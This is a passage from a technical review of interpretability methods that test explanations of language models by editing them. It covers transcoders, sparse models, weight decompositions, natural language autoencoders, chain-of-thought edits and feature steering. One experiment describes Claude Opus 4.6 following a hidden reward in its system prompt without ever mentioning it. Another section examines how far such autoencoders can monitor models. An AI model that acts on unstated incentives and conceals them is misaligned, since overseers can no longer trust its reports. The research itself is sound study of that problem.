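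Transferring an edit to the original model takes more than adding one vector, because a CLT feature writes to many layers. If an experimenter added all the feature's vectors while the model ran, the layer-2 vector could change what the layer-3 MLP computes, and the layer-3 vector would then add the same effect again. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the edit, and fix the real MLPs' outputs at those values. The model responds freely only after that range, except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

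This procedure nearly guarantees part of the result. A feature that takes input directly from the edited one changes by the amount on the edge, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that defined the edge. The experiment mainly tests the indirect effects, such as whether a change in feature A that changes feature B goes on to change feature C and the answer as the graph predicts.

The researchers also had to choose how strong to make each intervention. To change an answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal strength, because setting them to zero was not enough. When they switched on inactive features, they often used strengths well above normal. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. In the case studies, they also typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. A swap like the one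 from Texas to California is good evidence that the features do roughly what their labels describe, but the graph did not predict how large the intervention had to be.

Arithmetic allows more precise predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph shows one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 made the model answer 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

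### How far the predictions hold

In a broader check on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues deleted every feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, which supports using the graph to find the features that matter most for an edit. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, and the researchers ignored whether each effect was an increase or a decrease. Some of the agreement also comes from direct effects that the set-up nearly guarantees.

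A stricter check compares whole activation vectors. The researchers made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original, subtracted the unperturbed activations from each, and compared the two changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from the difference in direction, because a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ times the squared size of the true change, however well it is scaled.

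The mismatch then compounds from layer to layer. The predicted direction of the change gets gradually less accurate, while its predicted size can be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original, a larger residual stream leads to a larger divisor, which dampens the change, but in the replacement the divisor stays the same. Ordinary transcoders were not clearly better. They had a smaller squared error after one layer, but their errors then built up slightly faster.

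These results favour editing a model a few layers before the behaviour the edit is meant to change. But the check leaves out one source of failure, because the researchers froze attention in the original model too. In normal use, an edit can change which tokens the model attends to. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking B as correct, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in attention.

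Ameisen and colleagues use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean that the replacement model and the original respond to perturbations in the same way, which is interventional faithfulness applied to a replacement model. They write that they cannot guarantee it and have to verify it afterwards. They point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments mostly changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects. They would like to be able to predict how perturbing any feature, at any layer, affects any other.

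### High agreement with erratic edits

Agreement on outputs can be much higher than 50%. Mao and colleagues studied language models that write facts from a conversation to a memory, decide how to update it, and later read it to answer questions. For the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts, or 148 of 150, with 50 prompts for each of the three stages. They compared only one token per prompt, at a fixed position in a structured output, so the task was easier than the 50% test. In describing the measurement, they also do not specify whether the replacement included error terms, which would make agreement almost automatic.

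In the same small model, deleting the ten features that mattered most for writing facts changed the probability of the model's answer by only 0.004 more than deleting random features did. Mao and colleagues argue that 98.7% agreement rules out a poor replacement as the reason, and conclude that the model has no concentrated circuit for this stage. But the agreement was measured without editing the model, so it is not enough evidence for that conclusion.

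They also tried to improve the memory system by scaling the features for writing and reading. The table shows, in percent, the agreement of each replacement model and the share of facts the system recalled.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Next-token agreement** | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| **Recall, features unchanged** | 54.0 | 83.8 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| **Recall, features switched off** | 53.6 | 79.4 | 24.0 | 96.8 |
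| **Recall, features × 5** | 21.8 | 21.8 | 93.2 | 79.4 |
| **Recall, features × 10** | 54.6 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 96.4 |

Only the 8B model behaved roughly as the explanation implies. Switching off the features that supposedly record and retrieve facts made its recall collapse, and amplifying them improved it slightly. In the 14B model, switching off these features raised recall. In the 4B model, multiplying them by five ruined recall, but multiplying them by ten restored it. The agreement scores do not distinguish the 8B model from the others.

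### Sparse models and bridges

A different way to get a readable model is to train one with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted text equally well.

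One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Since the diagram shows the model's actual weights, deleting a connection in the diagram means setting one weight to zero.

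These circuits also led to correct predictions about new inputs. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context, so a very long list should dilute the signal. It did, and the model closed long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match the efficiency of dense ones. So they also trained sparse models to serve as explanations of an existing dense model, linked to it by *bridges*. Before each attention or MLP sublayer $i$, an encoder $f_i$ translates dense activations $\mathbf{h}^d_i$ into sparse ones, and a decoder $g_i$ translates sparse activations $\mathbf{h}^s_i$ back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training minimises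 three terms. The first asks for accurate translation in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NMSE}} = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(\mathbf{h}^d_i), \mathbf{h}^s_i\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(\mathbf{h}^s_i), \mathbf{h}^d_i\big),$$

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. The other two terms use hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{y}^d, S_i(f_i(\mathbf{h}^d_i))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s\to d} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{y}^d, D_i(g_i(\mathbf{h}^s_i))\big).$$

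$S_i$ and $D_i$ stand for running the rest of the sparse or dense model from sublayer $i$ onwards, and $\mathbf{y}^d$ is the dense model's normal output. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Training on the hybrid runs is stricter than only matching the two models' outputs, because each model must continue from the other's translated state. But all these states come from ordinary text, and no term in the loss rewards a correct response to an edit.

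Gao and colleagues transfer an edit to the dense model by first picking one channel in the sparse circuit. They calculate how much its activation would have to change at each token to match the alternative case, such as a single quotation mark instead of a double one. After correcting for the different scales of the two models, they multiply this change by the channel's row in the bridge and add the result to the dense model's activations. A strength between 0 and 1 sets how much of the change they apply.

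Gao and colleagues report two such edits, both in a four-layer dense model. In the first, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and the edit shifted the channel for quotation type towards "single". The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and the edit shifted a channel towards its value for "while True", which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose less steeply, which they describe as consistent with a partial edit. Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the researchers chose the channels by hand, and two cases are too few to estimate how often an edit would carry over to the original model.

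### Explanations made from the network's own weights

Bridges are necessary because the explanation and the network have different weights. *Parameter decomposition* avoids this by splitting the network's own weight matrices into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write a matrix as

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

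Each piece, or subcomponent, responds to one direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ in its input and writes along one direction $\mathbf{u}_c$ in its output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Changing what a piece writes, from $\mathbf{u}_c$ to $\mathbf{u}'_c$, is already a change of weights:

$$W' = W + (\mathbf{u}'_c - \mathbf{u}_c)\,\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}.$$

No further translation is needed. The prediction can still fail because a person may have misunderstood what the piece does, or because later layers may respond in unexpected ways.

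The VPD method includes edits in its training. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant subcomponents, both in random combinations and in combinations that an optimiser chooses to change the output most, and penalises any resulting change. Using different combinations matters because effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" subcomponents together would miss their individual effects.

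Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model uses an average of 205 per token. With only the important subcomponents left in place, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, levels the original had reached after about a tenth of its training. The decomposition held up only partly against deliberate attack, because some edits that should have no effect destroy the model's output. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination of unimportant subcomponents, but 40.2 after 320 steps.

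Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, changing its write vector so that the model would complete a colon with the letter "o". The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. When trained on 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did but disturbed text elsewhere more. When trained on 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The decomposition contributed to this result too, because the training examples were places where the subcomponent was important. They call the example cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have only a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

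VPD has had trouble with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B and asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same component. The score was 0.20, no better than guessing. Their own method, which learns the components together with features of the activations, scored 0.62, and they also used it on a matrix in a model of 8 billion parameters. To get these results, they left out VPD's training terms on the parameters and on removing components independently, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. These terms tie VPD's components to the original weights and prepare them for edits.

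Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the process much cheaper. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}W - \mathbf{h}AB\rVert^2$$

over typical activations $\mathbf{h}$, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Unit $i$ reads through column $i$ of $A$ and writes through row $i$ of $B$. For a single matrix, this took less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD needed for the same accuracy. Errors accumulated when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, and the loss came to 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries brought it down to 3.44. But the fine-tuning rewarded good predictions of text, not agreement with the original GPT-2, so some of the improvement may have come from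 computing things differently.

Yan and colleagues also used one unit to edit the original dense matrix. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they added a weight change that reads the same direction as the unit and writes towards "down" and away from "left". At the strongest setting, the score of "down" relative to "left" rose by 0.216, which raises the odds of "down" over "left" by about 24%. The output hardly changed on seven unrelated prompts, with an average KL divergence of 0.00004. For a similar gain, LoRA and an edit based on a random unit disturbed those prompts more. An edit that used the prompt's own activation, without any decomposition, did better than all of these.

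## Editing an explanation written in words

A piece of a weight matrix consists of numbers, so an edit to it can be applied to the network with arithmetic. An edit to an English description can't be applied directly. If a researcher changes "rabbit" to "mouse" in a paragraph about an activation, something has to turn the new wording back into a vector.

### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models called *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs). In each pair, the *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed.

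The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation takes the place of that token's usual starting vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip,

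$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid\mathbf{h})}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer AV writes about it, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the error cannot be traced back through a choice of words. It writes descriptions, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

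This loss would reward gibberish if the reconstructor could decode it, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and listed what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. In later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start.

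The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and 1 for a perfect one. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was still missing.

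Editing the text makes sense only if the reconstructor responds to its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the explanations probably did not rely on a private code between the two models.

### Adding the difference between two texts

To edit an activation, the researchers take the verbalizer's text, rewrite part of it, and pass both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results is the direction of the edit:

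$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\mathrm{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\mathrm{orig}}), \qquad \mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

They steer the model by adding this vector at one token and one layer. As with transcoders, using only the difference keeps out errors that both versions share. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies and found compositional structure in how NLAs map activations to language, which gives some reason to expect a difference between texts to be meaningful.

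The formula keeps the direction of $\Delta$ but discards its length. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the edit gives $\Delta$ = (0.03, −0.04). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector has length 2.5 and is (1.5, −2), so the activation becomes (4.5, 2). A $\Delta$ ten times as long would give the same result. An edit that hardly affects the reconstruction therefore changes the activation by as much as an edit that greatly affects the reconstruction, and the experimenter sets the size of that change by choosing $\alpha$.

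The first test used a rhyming couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and steered with the difference at the line break. From $\alpha = 0.5$ upwards, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, although neither rhymes with "grab it".

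Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Fewer than 80% of the completions ended in either word, and some were incoherent, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. They suggest three possible reasons. The plan may matter most at a layer other than the one the NLA reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly.

A variant of the experiment supports the first of these. The researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, rescaled to the original length, instead of adding a difference. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

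The steering vector might have made "mouse" and "house" more likely just because both words appear in the edited text. The second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but almost always gave an even one with it. The model never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the NLA's explanations.

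The researchers edited the explanation at the last character of the reward code so that it described a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. They averaged the differences from five explanations of that token, added the resulting vector there, and repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. Odd answers became much more common, more so than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Because the edit changed the description of the incentive without adding any new number, the vector is less likely to have worked by promoting particular words.

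However, the effect is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code greatly changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers before any edit. The result also depended on the sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

### False claims and good reconstructions

NLA explanations contain many claims that are plainly wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle the passage did not mention. For the couplet, the explanations quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

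*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, from a summer 2026 research programme, reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was 64% accurate on themes, 28% on named entities and 24% on details. In another experiment, the warm start trained an NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on statements about each text that Claude had written to be false. After full training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one with a normal warm start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible after full training, down from 21% after the warm start.

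One likely reason is that the false explanations still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached 0.67. The reconstructor may need little more than that paragraph, in which case errors in the rest of the explanation would have little effect on the reconstruction.

Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently, had a similar impression of his own version. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, he writes that its outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

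Training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. Accuracy rose substantially, but the NLAs lost some ability to report concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When the reward was applied throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a test in which NLAs were no more useful than the plain transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

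### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem arises because reconstruction rewards an explanation for identifying the activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the model is doing. Suppose an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the second half could be removed, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the edit changed the reconstructed vector.

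Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstructor's accuracy depends on whether the claims in an explanation are true. They deleted claims one at a time and found that the error grew more when they deleted true claims than when they deleted false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false claim also increased the error more when the claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. We would expect this if words that point to the right region of activation space reduce the error whether or not the claim is true. The test also covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Both patterns were noisy, so the test provides only weak evidence.

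A more direct test supports the objection. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA's reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than guessing.

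Those single-claim rewrites resemble the edits researchers use for steering. Such an edit may change the vector the reconstructor produces, yet the vector from the original wording may be no closer to the real activation than the vector from the edited wording. Steering with the difference between the two vectors can then change the model's behaviour even if the original explanation was wrong.

The reward experiment has the same gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the activation affects the choice, but it might represent the task instructions or a leaning towards some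 output rather than a belief.

On the weaker reading, the edit moved the answers in the predicted direction, but this does not show that the original explanation was right. That objection is persuasive, because writing "penalty" into an activation does not prove that the activation represented "reward" before. The reward experiment is still better evidence than a reconstruction score, since the edit could have failed to change the answers, and Šekrst and Geld accept that steering is the right kind of test.

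The result could also have a simpler explanation. Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers whenever it sees no reward, so an edit that only made the reward less clear to the model would produce odd numbers too. The random vector had a smaller effect, but that comparison does not establish whether the model represents even numbers as penalised or just as no longer rewarded. Asking the model for any number would help distinguish the two. It should avoid even numbers if it represents a penalty, and choose as it normally does if it has only stopped representing the reward.

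*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a test of this kind on 7-billion-parameter models trained to track a state that changes by known rules. The researchers edited the internal representation of one written state but left the visible text unchanged. The models applied the next rule to the edited state, and when that rule was changed, the result changed correctly. A vector that only favoured one output would have favoured it whichever rule came next.

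Šekrst and Geld propose using edits to check individual clauses. A researcher would rewrite the part of an explanation that states what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that clause no support. If it does, the researcher would steer with the difference and see whether the model behaves as the rewritten clause implies. The first step depends on the length of $\Delta$, so the researcher should measure it before the rescaling discards it.

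### One edit for many problems

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited explanations to make a model check its work less often. He trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, and chose one of the model's correct solutions to a competition problem. He used 35 points in the solution where the model was about to start a paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each point, he replaced the last paragraph of the NLA's explanation, which predicts the text that comes next, with a standard passage predicting that the derivation would continue. He averaged the 35 differences into one direction and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems.

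On 1,319 school-level maths questions, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, where checking is more often useful, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. The direction suppressed checks whether or not they were useful.

Vitenko also rewrote explanations to predict doubt and built a direction from them. This direction did not add doubtful paragraphs, but subtracting the original "continue" direction did.

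The NLA explained only about 30% of the variance in activations from reasoning, so a steering direction can be useful even when the reconstruction is poor. The extracted explanation may also be unnecessary, because Vitenko did not test ordinary hand-written texts in place of the verbalizer's. If those worked equally well, the reconstructor would only be turning instructions into steering vectors.

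The explanations did contain relevant information. Just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", 43.6% of the explanations included that word, compared with 1.7% before ordinary paragraphs. But this is observational faithfulness, and it does not show whether the steering depended on that information.

### Reasoning that the model reads back

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model produces this text without an interpretability method and then reads it back as input, so an edit needs no reconstructor. The experimenter changes the words, and the network computes new activations from them with its usual weights. But the original question also stays in the input, so the model may reach its answer without using the written steps, much as a residual path carries information around a concept layer.

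In an early study of such edits, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer, or replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was closer to 6%.

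The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning produced a similar ranking of tasks. Without reasoning, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, which may be why it relied on the reasoning more for algebra. However, on a set of logic questions, editing the reasoning changed many answers even though reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. These models predate models trained to reason at length.

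A newer study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects from adding a single sentence. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose immediately. The table shows how often it switched to that move, depending on how much probability it had given to the move it originally made.

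| Probability of the original move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the sentence clearly mattered. But the non-neutral sentence named a move, so it was closer to a suggestion than to a correction of one step in the argument. The model also had no chance to continue reasoning and reject the sentence. The switch rates therefore measure the text's influence on an immediate choice, and may overstate its effect on a decision the model can reconsider.

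Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the choice by editing activations at up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. These activations predicted fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole state of those tokens with the state from a different decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. An added sentence gives the model new activations at every layer, which may partly explain why adding one worked so much better.

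A decision does not always change when the written reasoning does. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four language models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding. The researchers edited the prompt, not the plan, and measured the language of the plans and the average distance between bid and value.

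| Addition to the prompt | Language counted in the plans | Share of plans | Average bid error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the worst case for each bid | Worst-case language | 2% → 43% | $3.24 → $3.07 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | The same principle | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| An outline of what follows from winning or losing | The correct payment rule | 33.0% → 32.7% | $3.20 → $1.29 |

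The request to consider the worst case greatly changed the plans but had no detectable effect on the average bid, because Claude and Gemma bid better while Gemini and GPT-4o bid worse. The other two additions improved the bids, although the corresponding language did not become more common. Zhu and colleagues chose these four older models because they still made enough mistakes to study.

The edits were made to the prompt, so these results do not show that the models ignored their plans. When a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). The models could write about worst cases and still choose much the same amount. Changing the amount in the plan itself would test more directly whether the bid depends on what the model has written.

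## Steering a network with identified features

An SAE feature is a direction in activation space, so editing it doesn't require a reconstructor to turn words into a vector. To weaken a "refusing a request" feature, an experimenter can compute the new activation with simple arithmetic. Tests of whether the network then refuses less often have given very uneven results.

### Adding, clamping and removing

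The simplest operation adds the decoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ of feature $i$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the same at every token, whether or not the feature was already active there.

*Clamping* sets the feature to a fixed value $s$. The experimenter encodes the activation, overwrites the feature's entry with $s$ and decodes the result. But the SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. Passing only the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ to the next layer could therefore discard up to 35% of the variance, on top of the intended edit. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error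 $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ back in:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \big(s - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\mathbf{w}_i + (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} + \big(s - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\mathbf{w}_i.$$

The rebuilt activation cancels out, so clamping a feature is equivalent to adding its direction, scaled by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids reconstruction error by using the sparse autoencoder (SAE) only as a list of directions and adding the chosen one directly to the activation.

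The third operation removes a direction altogether. With $\mathbf{u}$ as the feature's direction scaled to length 1,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}.$$

This isn't the same as clamping the feature to zero, because other features can point partly in the same direction.

Suppose an SAE without an offset has the directions $\mathbf{w}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. For the activation (5.5, 3.5), it gives the first feature a strength of 2 and the second a strength of 5. The rebuilt activation is (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4), and the error is (0.5, −0.5).

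| Operation on the first feature | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add 3 times its direction | (8.5, 3.5) |
| Clamp it to 10 | (13.5, 3.5) |
| Clamp it to 0 | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Remove its direction | (0, 3.5) |

Clamping the first feature to 0 subtracts only the 2 that the SAE attributes to it. Removing its direction subtracts 5.5, of which 3 came from the second feature and 0.5 from the error. The error term is needed because clamping the first feature to 2, the value it already has, should change nothing, but without the error term it would move the activation from (5.5, 3.5) to (5, 4).

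### Choosing the strength

These formulas don't determine how strong an edit should be, so experimenters usually try several strengths and keep one that works, as they do when steering from edited text. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and typically tried multiples from −10 to 10. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's natural range. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features are normally active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

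Negative values are always outside the natural range because the encoder never outputs them. Interchange interventions therefore cannot test most of these edits.

Steering strengths are also hard to compare between papers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) multiply the steering factor by the value of the most active feature on the prompt, so their factor of 10 may be a much larger or smaller change than ten times a feature's own maximum.

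### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration of feature steering dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic also presented the steered model to the public, and its *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies came to focus on the bridge.

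The researchers had labelled the feature from texts in which it was active, then steered the model on prompts where it was inactive. The label, "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", therefore predicted the topic of output it had not been fitted to, but it did not predict that the model would claim to be the bridge.

A feature for errors in computer code gave more specific results. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model respond to a correct program with an invented error message. When the feature was set to minus five times its maximum and the program contained a misspelled variable name, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake. The two edits had opposite effects, as the label implies, which makes it less likely that the steering only disrupted the model. Templeton and colleagues selected these cases to show that such features exist,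 and they did not rigorously compare steering with other methods.

### Social bias and unpredicted changes

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested the same model more systematically. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, out of millions. They varied the strength of each from −20 to 20 and measured the effect on two tests of general and biomedical knowledge, on BBQ (questions that measure nine forms of social bias), and on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

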